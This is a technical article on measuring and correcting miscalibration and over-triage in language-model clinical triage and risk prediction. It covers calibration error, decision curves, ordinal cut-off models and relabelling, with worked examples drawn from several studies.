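An average can hide errors that cancel out. To draw a reliability curve, researchers group patients by stated risk, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot each group's average stated risk on the horizontal axis against its observed event rate on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point falls below the diagonal when the model overstates that group's risk and above it when the model understates it, so the curve shows which risk groups the error affects.

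Expected calibration error reduces the curve to one number. For each group, it takes the gap between the stated and observed rates, ignores the sign, and multiplies by the group's share of all patients. It then adds up the results:

calibration error = sum of (group's share of patients × |stated rate − observed rate|)

Expected calibration error uses the absolute difference between stated and observed risk, so it doesn't show whether a model overstates or understates risk. A model that states 20% when 10% of patients have the event scores 0.10, and so does a model that states 10% when 20% have it. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), has the same limitation, since either error adds exactly 0.01 to it. Leaving the absolute value out of the calibration error would keep the direction, but the sum would equal the average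 stated risk minus the observed rate, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel out. A study should therefore publish the calibration curve as well as the score.

Many studies also calculate calibration error from the model's confidence in its chosen label instead of from a stated risk. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for five models in September 2026, using 135 decision points from *CARE-Bench*. The models stated a probability for each of four actions, and their calibration error ranged from 0.133 for DeepSeek Flash to 0.317 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A baseline that ignored the patient and always stated how common each action was in another set of cases had an error of 0.009, so a low calibration error doesn't prove that a model can tell patients apart.

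It also does not rule out over-assignment. You et al. also tested the models on 453 health conversations that physicians had sorted into three categories. In the middle category, the need for emergency care depended on a fact missing from the conversation. The table shows the results for Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option. The counts were calculated from the published rates.

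| Physicians' category | Called non-emergency | Called conditional | Called emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency | 73 | 61 | 0 |
| Conditional | 5 | 154 | 21 |
| Emergency | 0 | 6 | 133 |

Jev's calibration error was only 0.081, yet 82 of its 93 errors were too urgent.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports an even lower error, 0.025, for a small model called Laya-421M. When asked whether vignettes met the most urgent ESI level, level 1, the model answered "false" for 85% of them and missed two-thirds of the level 1 emergencies. Larger models caught every level 1 patient but also answered "true" for 72% to 100% of patients at levels 2 and 3. When the researchers specified in the question that levels 2 to 5 did not count, those false alarms disappeared and the calibration error fell to between a third and a quarter of its earlier value. Much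 of the apparent miscalibration came from the original question, which left the boundary of level 1 unclear.

Training can reduce calibration error. In *TRIAGE* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, cut a model's average error in predicting patient risk from 0.180 to 0.038. These figures don't show whether the model's risk estimates before training were too high or too low.

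### Checking ordered levels

On a scale from A to D, the same checks apply to the probability that a patient is at or above each level. In an invented example, a model's average probabilities are 40% for A, 25% for B, 25% for C and 10% for D, while the true shares of patients are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%.

| Boundary | Average stated probability | Observed share | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
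| B or above | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| C or above | 35% | 20% | 0.57 |
| D | 10% | 5% | 0.50 |

The model's probabilities overstate urgency at every boundary, by 10, 15 and 5 percentage points. These gaps add up to 0.30 levels, the average amount by which the probabilities place patients too high. This figure doesn't depend on which label the model chooses, so it can differ from the mean directed error of the labels.

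Checking probabilities at the boundaries between risk levels is clearer than checking each level separately. If a model gives level B a probability of 25% when 30% of patients belong there, it could be placing B patients too high or too low. Comparing the predicted and actual share of patients above each boundary shows the direction of the error, and each boundary can have its own intercept, slope and reliability curve.

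This method needs a probability for every level, so a single confidence rating is not enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) used a prompt that asks for a model's best few guesses and the probability of each. On a four-level scale, asking for four guesses would give a probability for every level. Options that have no place in the order of levels must be handled separately, such as requesting more information, which was one of the four actions in the test by You and colleagues. Unless each boundary between levels corresponds to an outcome, such as admission to intensive care, the "observed share" still comes from someone's reference labels.

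### ChatGPT and two specialists in intensive care

Some patients lose blood flow to part of the brain several days after a brain aneurysm bursts. This complication, called delayed cerebral ischemia, is hard to predict. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, compared ChatGPT's predictions with those of two intensive care specialists. Unusually, they asked the model for a risk category, a percentage risk and a percentage confidence, so the three can be compared.

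The study used the records of 216 patients treated at a Turkish hospital. A panel that had not seen the predictions decided that 60 patients had developed the complication and 141 had not. It could not classify the other 15, which left 201 for the main analysis. In May 2026, the researchers entered each patient's data into ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking) at three stages, first with data from day 1, then from days 1 and 3, and then from days 1, 3 and 5. The specialists received the same data and chose a category and one of four risk ranges, such as 26–50%.

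The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination here. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the complication received a higher stated risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Measure | Day 1 | Days 1 and 3 | Days 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.747 |
| AUC, the two specialists | 0.724 and 0.712 | 0.728 and 0.725 | 0.764 and 0.738 |
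| Model's calibration intercept | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Model's calibration slope | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Affected patients the model called low-risk (of 60) | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Affected patients the specialists called low-risk (of 60) | 9 and 14 | 7 and 12 | 9 and 10 |

The model ranked patients about as well as the specialists, meeting the researchers' criterion of not being worse by more than 0.10. However, the day 1 result no longer met that criterion when Ay and colleagues sorted the model's percentages into the specialists' four broader ranges. The model also did not clearly outperform SEBES, a simple score for brain swelling on the first scan, which had an AUC of 0.716.

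The model gave fewer patients false reassurance than the specialists did because it rated fewer patients low-risk. It rated only 30.5% of the unaffected patients low-risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists. Under the model's ratings, the other 69.5% would have counted as moderate or high risk and might have received extra scans or closer monitoring.

Overstated probabilities explain some of this caution, but probably not all of it. By the third stage, the intercept was −0.35, clearly below zero, and correcting for it would lower a stated risk of 38% to about 30%. On day 1, however, the stated risks were almost exactly right on average, and the model already falsely reassured fewer patients than either specialist. This suggests that the model used a low cut-off for moving patients out of the "low" category, although it falsely reassured only two fewer patients than the first specialist.

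The overstatement at the third stage was probably larger than the intercept shows. Sixteen of the 60 affected patients already had documented signs of the complication by day 5, so the model wasn't predicting it for them. Removing each of these patients lowers the observed total by one event but the predicted total by less than one, so the remaining predictions must exceed the observed rate by more. Ay and colleagues did remove these patients when they rechecked discrimination, and the apparent improvement from day 1 to day 5 almost vanished.

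The model's stated confidence was nearly useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones. It averaged about 74% when the model was right and 73% when it was wrong, and about a quarter of the predictions with at least 75% confidence were wrong. The confidence was also less repeatable than the stated risk. When the researchers ran the model three times on 20 patients, agreement between runs was 0.527 for the confidence and 0.968 for the risk, where 1 is perfect.

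The results cover one hospital and only patients who were still there on day 5. Thirteen others had died or been declared brain-dead by then, so the study can't show how the model would rate the sickest patients.

### Other tests of stated risk

Models overstated risk more in a study of Chinese university students. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability that a student would score above the cut-off on a depression questionnaire, based on the student's answers to other questionnaires. Of the 2,186 students in the test, 24.4% scored above it. The intercept was −0.95 for a GPT model and −1.21 for a Gemini model, so a stated risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 28% and 23% respectively. The prompts that worked best for these models contained equal numbers of positive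 and negative examples, which may have made high scores seem more common than they were. Logistic regression, a conventional statistical method, also overstated risk for the same students, with an intercept of −1.39, so the problem isn't unique to language models.

For *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in August 2025 for the chance that each of 175 Japanese patients with a brain bleed would be dead or disabled at discharge. Both models ranked patients as well as a purpose-built model, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.85, but they understated the risk rather than overstating it. GPT-5's Brier score was worse than it would have been if the model had given every patient the average risk.

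In that study, 79.4% of patients had a poor outcome. A model that tends to state middling probabilities would understate risk in such a group and overstate it where the event is rare, which would fit both results. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but they show that a model's calibration in one group of patients can't be assumed to hold in another.

### Decision curves

Calibration measures don't show whether an error is large enough to matter for a decision. Decision-curve analysis addresses this by calculating the net benefit of acting on a model's stated risks at a chosen cut-off *t*:

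net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)) ÷ number of patients

The weight on false positives comes from the same rule that sets the cut-off. At a cut-off of 16.7%, this weight is 0.2, so five false alarms cancel out one correctly identified patient. Researchers repeat the calculation at many cut-offs and compare the model with treating everyone as high-risk and with treating no one as high-risk, which always has a net benefit of zero.

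In the earlier example, 1,000 patients had a stated risk of 20% and 100 had the event. At a cut-off of 16.7%, the model labels everyone high-risk, and its net benefit is (100 − 900 × 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = −0.08. Labelling no one high-risk would be better, with a net benefit of 0.

GPT-5.5 Thinking did better than this in the cerebral ischemia study. Its net benefit exceeded that of both simple policies, particularly at low to moderate cut-offs, and its curve largely overlapped with the specialists' curves. The published rates are enough to calculate net benefit at one cut-off, 35% at the third stage. At that cut-off, the model flagged 47 of the 60 affected patients and 52 of the 141 unaffected ones, for a net benefit of about 0.09, compared with −0.08 for flagging everyone. The model's figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same patients.

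For the patients with a brain bleed, GPT-5's understated risks made its advice worse at some cut-offs than assuming a poor outcome for everyone. At a cut-off of 50%, its net benefit was 0.50, compared with 0.59 for that assumption. At 80%, GPT-5 did better, with 0.16 compared with −0.03. GPT-4.1 ranked patients almost identically but reached 0.61 and 0.35 at the same cut-offs, so good ranking alone evidently doesn't make a model's stated risks safe to act on. When Matsumoto and colleagues added the purpose-built model's prediction to the prompt, GPT-5's net benefit rose to 0.59 and 0.46.

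### Stated confidence in 16,107 emergency visits

The largest of these tests measured confidence, so it can't show that models overstated risk. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used all 16,107 visits by adults who walked into a German university emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. It compared the models' ESI levels with those assigned by specialised nurses.

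Weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and only the method that took the model through the ESI one question at a time reached substantial agreement. The calibration error of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.099 to 0.355. Most models were overconfident, meaning that their levels matched the nurses' less often than their stated confidence implied. A mismatched level could have been more or less urgent than the nurse's, and some mismatches may have been the nurses' errors.

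*Prompt for a) individual models and b) ensemble setting*, which appears to contain the study's prompts, defines confidence as certainty "given data completeness and ambiguity" and instructs the model to lower it when values are missing. A patient with a complete record and a 5% risk could therefore get a higher confidence than a patient with missing vital signs and a 60% risk. Confidence defined this way also doesn't quite match the chance that the level is correct, since one example in the prompt gives the intended answer, level 4, a confidence of only 30%.

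The same document describes the question-by-question method, which used GPT-5.1. As described, the method departs from the ESI in two ways, both of which favor less urgent levels. A patient who needs one type of resource and has normal vital signs goes to level 5 instead of level 4, and a patient who needs several types stays at level 3 even if the vital signs are abnormal. If the program followed this description, the method with the best kappa was biased toward under-triage, and neither kappa nor calibration error would show this.

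### When a model states no usable probability

Some prompts rule out a stated probability. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, GPT-4o had to answer only "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a patient was at high risk of dying in hospital. Researchers can sometimes get more information from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or word fragment).

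Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, did this for four open models that labelled people's risk of diabetes as high or low. They added up the probabilities of the different spellings of each word, such as "HIGH" and "High", and calculated

P(high) ÷ (P(high) + P(low))

If the spellings of "high" have a total probability of 60% and those of "low" have 20%, the result is 75%.

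When a model labels someone's diabetes risk "high" or "low", the probability it assigns to "high" is different from the person's probability of developing diabetes. A model might treat any risk above 10% as high, and so assign 95% to "high" for someone with a 20% risk. Comparing that 95% with the proportion of such people who develop diabetes would make the model seem to overstate risk, when it had only applied a low cut-off. Asking whether the person will develop diabetes, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers, avoids this problem.

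Another option is to have the model write a percentage and read the probabilities of the digits. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the first digit after "0." and takes the middle of the range it stands for, so that 1 counts as 0.15 and 2 as 0.25. If the digits 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the estimate is

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.22

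The paper applies this to confidence, but the same formula works for a patient's risk. It produces a finer scale than using only the most likely digit, which would give 0.15.

Token probabilities can be more accurate than the probabilities a model states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that token probabilities had lower Brier scores for every model it tested, though the scores for GPT-4o were close, at 0.09 and 0.10. The models are several generations old, and the test used exam questions rather than estimates of patients' risk. Many commercial services also don't provide token probabilities.

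Repeated sampling estimates label probabilities from a model's answers alone. Researchers send the same case several times and count how often each risk level comes back. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which examines how studies measure confidence, describes a study that used ten samples because token probabilities were unavailable. Ten samples give a coarse estimate. If a model chooses "high" 20% of the time, the estimate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points.

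More samples would reduce this noise, but they would still measure only how consistently the model answers, and a model can consistently overrate the same patient. Yang and colleagues repeated their questions for 2,258 other students and found that the GPT model gave inconsistent answers for 23.6% of them, compared with 1.5% for the Gemini model. Yet the Gemini model's stated risks had been further above the observed rate.

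## Separating shifted cut-offs from poor ranking, and correcting them

A chatbot that sends too many people to the emergency department may still rank them correctly, with the sickest at the top, but set the cut-off too low. Raising the cut-off would then spare many people an unnecessary visit and do little harm. But if the chatbot ranks patients badly, raising the cut-off also turns away people who need emergency care.

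### Three faults with similar symptoms

| Fault | How to recognise it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated probabilities | The stated risks add up to more events than occur, even if sicker patients get higher risks | Recalibrating the probabilities |
| Low cut-offs | The model ranks patients well, but its label changes at a lower risk than the agreed error costs justify | Raising the cut-offs, stating the costs in the prompt, or relabelling the answers |
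| Poor ranking | Sicker patients often get the same level as less sick ones, or a lower one | Better information, another method or another model |

Overstated probabilities and low cut-offs can produce identical labels. Suppose a hospital wants to send anyone with a risk above 10% to the emergency department, and a patient's true risk is 8%. A model that estimates 20% and applies the hospital's cut-off will send this patient, and so will a model that correctly estimates 8% but applies a 5% cut-off. If a model returns only labels, nobody can tell which fault it has, but changing the labels can correct either.

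In the emergency vignettes that Yamin and colleagues used, the models ranked cases well, with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99, but their default cut-offs differed widely, so ranking was not the main problem. The models ranked borderline cases less well than clear ones. The AUC fell to between 0.88 and 0.94 when the researchers also counted cases as emergencies if physicians were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department.

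The wording of a question can also shift a cut-off. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, a question that asked only about "immediate care" at first led the larger models to treat most patients at ESI levels 2 and 3 as level 1. The same models answered no for every patient at levels 4 and 5, so they had separated urgent patients from non-urgent ones but set the cut-off too low.

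### Measuring the ranking

Weilnhammer and colleagues measured how well each chatbot ranked the psychiatric vignettes with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ_b. It compares cases two at a time. A pair is concordant if the case with the higher true level also received the higher assigned level, and discordant if it received the lower one. Then

τ_b = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ √(pairs with different true levels × pairs with different assigned levels)

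A value of 1 means perfect agreement in rank, 0 means none and −1 means a reversed order.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's published results show how high τ_b can be when accuracy is low. The table below follows from those results, assuming no error spanned three levels. Four answers must have been two levels too urgent, and the table puts them all in row B, although some may belong in row A.

| True level | Assigned A | Assigned B | Assigned C | Assigned D |
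|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 24 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 22 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

Only 48 of the 112 answers are correct, or 42.9%. But of the 4,704 pairs with different true levels, 3,720 are concordant and only 24 are discordant. The rest are ties. Since 4,168 pairs have different assigned levels,

τ_b = (3,720 − 24) ÷ √(4,704 × 4,168) = 0.83

Across the 15 chatbots, τ_b ranged only from 0.785 to 0.867, while accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.6%. The two were barely related (a rank correlation of 0.225, which could easily be chance), so most of the variation in accuracy must come from where the chatbots place their cut-offs.

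τ_b can be high even when a model separates two adjacent levels poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the emergency label to all 28 level D cases and to 22 of the 28 level C cases. We can't tell from its letter labels whether it would have ranked those 22 below the true emergencies on a finer scale.

### Separating slopes from cut-offs

A threshold model represents ranking and cut-offs separately. It assumes that the levels come from an underlying continuous score, which cut-offs divide into one range per level. *Ordinal Regression as Structured Classification* (2019) notes that these ranges can have any width. A chatbot can therefore have a narrow range for B and a wide one for D.

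The cumulative-logit model is the usual version. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) gives its general form, with a separate intercept for each boundary and one slope that all boundaries share. For a chatbot's labels, with the true levels scored from A = 1 to D = 4, it can be written as

log-odds of receiving level *k* or higher = slope × true level − cut-off for *k*

A steep slope means that the assigned level depends strongly on the true one. The cut-offs determine how readily the chatbot assigns each level. Three invented chatbots show the difference at the boundary between C and D:

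| Chatbot | Slope | Cut-off for D | Level C cases called D | Level D cases called D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 10.5 | 18% | 82% |
| Y | 3 | 8.5 | 62% | 97% |
| Z | 1 | 3.5 | 38% | 62% |

X and Y discriminate equally well, and moving Y's cut-off to 10.5 would make its results match X's. Z ranks cases poorly. To catch 97% of emergencies, it would need a cut-off of 0.5, which would also label 92% of level C cases as emergencies.

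Weilnhammer and colleagues fitted models of this kind to all 15 chatbots. Giving each chatbot its own cut-offs greatly improved the fit, with a test statistic of 298, which would average about 42 if the chatbots shared the same cut-offs. Giving each chatbot its own slope as well didn't improve it further, since that statistic was 12.2 and chance alone would produce about 14. The chatbots therefore differed mainly in their cut-offs, but similar slopes don't prove that any of the slopes is steep enough for clinical use.

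### Relabelling by hand

Order-preserving relabelling replaces each letter a model gives with another letter, without reversing the order of any two levels. For example, every C can become a B, as long as no A or B becomes a C or D. Picking the most common true level in each column of the confusion matrix maximises accuracy.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gives:

- A stays A.
- B becomes A, because all 14 cases it called B were truly A.
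- C becomes B, because 24 of the 30 cases it called C were truly B.
- D stays D, because 28 of the 54 cases it called D were true emergencies.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 (42.9%) | 80 (71.4%) |
| Too urgent | 64 | 26 |
| Not urgent enough | 0 | 6 |
| Emergencies recognised | 28 of 28 | 28 of 28 |

Accuracy rises by more than 28 percentage points, but the relabelled model never assigns level C. Six people who should be seen within two days would now be told they can wait a week. Emergency sensitivity doesn't reflect this harm because none of the six is an emergency case.

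Changing B to A has no downside here. Changing C to B corrects 24 answers and makes six too low, so it is worthwhile only if making a level C patient wait up to a week is less than four times as bad as giving a level B patient an unnecessarily early appointment. Maximising accuracy does not account for this difference in harm because it treats all errors as equally serious.

The best relabelling also depends on the mix of patients. Suppose 1,000 people come from the milder population used earlier, with 50% at level A, 30% at B, 15% at C and 5% at D. At the error rates in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro would label about 211 of them as emergencies (level D), of whom 118 would actually be level C and only 50 level D. The relabelling that maximises accuracy would change every D to a C and miss all 50 emergencies. Anyone fitting a relabelling to ordinary patients should therefore weight errors by their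 seriousness or set a minimum emergency sensitivity.

Weilnhammer and colleagues set no such minimum, but a quarter of their vignettes were emergencies. They chose the best relabelling for each chatbot using its answers to messages written by Claude Opus 4.6, then applied it unchanged to the chatbot's new answers to messages written by GPT-5.4. Mean accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%. All 13 chatbots still available for the test improved, and none recognised fewer emergencies.

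This is good evidence that the chatbots' errors are consistent enough to correct. It is much weaker evidence that a relabelling would work for new patients, because the new messages were based on the same 112 cases. A stricter test would fit the relabelling to some of the 28 combinations of condition and risk and apply it to the others. Relabelling also reproduces any mistakes in the reference labels. Clinicians thought several level B vignettes belonged at level C, and changing a chatbot's C to a B would make its answers to those vignettes worse.

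### Comparing patients in pairs

A more direct test of ranking is to show a model two patients and ask which one is sicker. The model doesn't choose a risk level, so cut-offs can't affect its answer, and it can't give both patients the same label when it is uncertain.

Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, did this with records of 228,104 visits to two children's hospitals in Northern California. They paired children with different nurse-assigned ESI levels and asked GPT-5-mini to pick the more urgent one, with guidance from the ESI handbook in the prompt. The model picked correctly in 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows accuracy by the two children's ESI levels.

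| | ESI 2 | ESI 3 | ESI 4 | ESI 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESI 1 | 61% | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| ESI 2 | | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| ESI 3 | | | 65% | 81% |
| ESI 4 | | | | 70% |

The model rarely confused children who were far apart on the scale, but it had much more trouble with neighbouring levels, including levels 1 and 2, where a mistake can be most dangerous. Half of all pairs matched a level 3 child with a level 4 child, which lowered overall accuracy. Accuracy was 87% among pairs at least two levels apart. A single ranking score therefore depends on which patients the researchers compare, much as accuracy depends on prevalence.

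Some of the disagreement could come from the nurses' levels. When Narang and colleagues used later events as the reference instead, GPT-5-mini identified which child had been admitted to hospital in 85% of pairs, compared with 91% for the nurses' levels. It did at least as well as the nurses' levels at identifying which child had a longer stay in intensive care or died within 30 days. But the model read notes doctors wrote after triage, so it may have had information the nurses lacked.

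The model was also biased towards ranking younger children as sicker. In comparisons between an infant and an adolescent, it was right 89% of the time when the infant was sicker, but only 52% when the adolescent was. Nurses tend to over-triage young children too, so the model apparently exaggerated a bias already present in the reference.

A single relabelling can't correct a preference like this, because a healthy infant and a sick adolescent who were given the same label would still share a label afterwards. Relabelling each age group separately might remove some of the preference, but it wouldn't remove all the ranking errors, since accuracy was only 72% to 79% even when both children were in the same age group.

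### Anchoring on the main complaint

The conversations in Srirag and colleagues' study show a deeper ranking problem. A triage conversation usually starts with the main reason for the visit, and the nurse then learns about other symptoms, medical history and vital signs. The six models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were no better at choosing an ESI level after the full conversation than after its first four turns. On the simulated conversations, weighted kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 after four turns and from 0.33 to 0.46 at the end.

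Srirag and colleagues removed parts of the conversation to find out which ones mattered. Removing the opening exchange changed the models' agreement with the correct levels, but removing later turns had almost no effect.

The models could find the later information but didn't use it well when choosing a level. When asked, they could work out the chief complaint from the rest of the conversation, and Claude and GPT both identified more warning signs in the most urgent cases than in the mildest. Yet in the four models whose probabilities were available, the probability of the correct level typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value as the conversation went on.

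Suppose two patients both begin by mentioning stomach pain, and one later says they have fainted twice. If the opening complaint alone determines the label, both might get level 3. Relabelling can't separate them, because it changes every level 3 label in the same way. Moving level 3 to a more urgent level would over-triage the patient who didn't report fainting, and leaving it unchanged would under-triage the one who did.

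Emergency clinicians did much better than the models with the same conversations. Srirag and colleagues let three clinicians and the models decide when they had enough information to choose a level. The clinicians waited longer than the models and reached kappas of 0.89 to 0.94 on 50 conversations, while the best model reached 0.295.

### Prompts, retrieval and explicit rules

Asking a model several times helps little when it makes the same mistake each time. In the psychiatric test, taking the majority of three answers raised accuracy only from 50.6% to 51.7%. Combining different models may not help much either, because the models in the conversation study agreed with one another more than with the correct levels.

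Other remedies can change the error rates substantially, but reducing over-triage is only useful if under-triage doesn't rise too much. The table shows changes in both. The rows involve different patients and scales, so only the change within each row is informative.

| Remedy | Model and cases | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, as calculated above | Gemini 2.5 Pro, psychiatric vignettes | 57.1% → 23.2% | 0% → 5.4% |
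| Prompting | Claude Haiku 4.5, CARE-Bench | 42.4% → 21.2% | 5.6% → 14.9% |
| Added triage rules | Heerschap's tool, MIMIC-IV records | 29.5% → 27.4% | 13.1% → 29.8% |
| Retrieval of guidelines and past cases | DeepSeek-V3, Hong Kong records | 28.8% → 12.7% | 1.7% → 1.3% |
| Guideline text in the prompt | GPT-5.2, telephone scenarios | 44% → 4% | 10% → 5% |
| Guideline questions with a fixed rule | GPT-5.2, telephone scenarios | 44% → 2% | 10% → 4% |

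**Stepwise prompts** have had mixed results. A program that took GPT-5.1 through the ESI one question at a time had the best kappa in the large German study, but a prompt to reason step by step made Gemini 3 Flash assign level 1 to nearly everyone. Srirag and colleagues tested a prompt that made the models extract the clinical facts and plan before answering. By the end of the simulated conversations, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's kappa from 0.346 to 0.263 and GPT-5.5's from 0.332 to 0.266. Kappa doesn't show whether the added errors were too urgent or not urgent enough, but the prompt also told the models to choose the most urgent level that fitted, which could have pushed labels upward.

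Retrieval worked better in the Hong Kong study. Wong and Wong had DeepSeek-V3 select up to two relevant sections of the local triage guidelines and find similar patients among 3,000 past visits. The model then made separate recommendations based on the patient's risk, the guidelines and the past cases, and reconciled them. With the five categories grouped into immediate (1 and 2), urgent (3) and non-urgent (4 and 5), over-triage fell from 68 of 236 patients to 30.

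Under-triage fell only from four patients to three, but the errors affected different triage groups. The published rates imply that the plain model placed four urgent patients in the non-urgent group and recognised all 46 immediate patients. With retrieval, no urgent patients were placed in the non-urgent group, but three immediate patients were placed in the urgent group. At that hospital, urgent patients typically wait about 32 minutes and non-urgent patients about four hours. Which set of errors is worse depends on how quickly those patients needed treatment. The numbers are too small to show that retrieval caused the difference.

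When Wong and Wong tested the two sources separately, guidelines helped most with category 1 and past cases helped most with categories 3 and 4. Past cases may work partly by showing the model where local nurses set the boundaries between categories, which would correct its cut-offs rather than its ranking. The study did not compare retrieval with a simple relabelling of the plain model's answers, which would help to settle this.

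**Explicit rules** replace the model's own final decision. *ALLMTS* describes a system for telephone triage that uses 314 commercial guidelines written for nurses. GPT-5.2 picks the guideline that fits the caller's complaint and answers its yes-or-no questions, which run from the most urgent level to the least. The first "yes" determines the level of care. On 566 scenarios, the system raised accuracy from 47% to 95% and almost eliminated over-triage. Simply putting the selected guideline's text in the prompt gave 90% accuracy, so most of the improvement came from having the guideline.

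The test strongly favours the system, because the guidelines' publisher wrote each scenario to test a particular question in one guideline. On two sets of vignettes from elsewhere, accuracy was only 41% and 58%, and under-triage was more common than over-triage (34% against 25%, and 29% against 13%). In the first set, more than half of the errors occurred because no question got a "yes", which the researchers counted as under-triage. The system treats anything the notes don't mention as absent. This works when the notes are complete, but a caller who forgets to mention chest pain could get too low a triage level. The developers are working on a version that can ask follow-up questions.

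Rewarding a model for caution during training tends to replace under-triage with over-triage, so this method suits a model that misses too many emergencies better than one that already assigns too many high-risk labels.

### Local validation and monitoring

A hospital can set its own cut-off if the model states probabilities. Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The hospital then chooses the cut-off that would have given the lowest total of misses and false alarms in that sample, weighted by that judgment. This can work even if the probabilities are too high, provided that the model ranks patients well and the relationship between its estimates and real outcomes stays the same. If that relationship may have changed, the hospital needs to repeat the exercise.

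The sample must contain enough emergencies to estimate sensitivity precisely. If 5% of patients are emergencies, a random sample of 200 will include about ten. A model that correctly identifies nine of them could have a true sensitivity for emergencies from about 55% to nearly 100%. Reviewing extra emergencies makes the estimate more precise, and the hospital can then weight the error rates at each level by its usual mix of patients.

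Wong and Wong recommend starting in "shadow mode", in which the tool assigns levels that don't affect care. In the next stage they propose, the tool would alert a senior nurse when a patient might be under-triaged. Over-assignment at that stage would produce too many false alerts, and nurses might start to ignore them.

After deployment, the simplest thing to monitor is the share of patients who receive each level, which requires no reference labels. If a model normally calls 13.5% of patients emergencies, chance alone would usually keep the share between about 11% and 16% in a month with 1,000 patients. A rise to 18% would need an explanation, such as sicker patients, a change in how staff write notes, or a change in the model. Running a fixed set of old cases through the model each month helps distinguish these explanations, because only a change in the model or its prompt should change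 those answers much.

Clinicians should also review a random sample of patients at every risk level, because errors in opposite directions can leave the share of patients at each level unchanged. The sample should include the lowest level, where the most serious under-triage would appear.

A new model version can make an old correction harmful. Suppose a hospital relabelled Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as in the example above, and its supplier then switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new version gets 76 of the 112 psychiatric vignettes right without any correction. With the old relabelling, it would get about 67 right, and answers that were not urgent enough would rise from one to 24. One patient with a true emergency would be told to wait up to a week. Monitoring the model's letter answers before relabelling could reveal the switch, because the new version answers A for 26 of the vignettes and the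 old one for 14.
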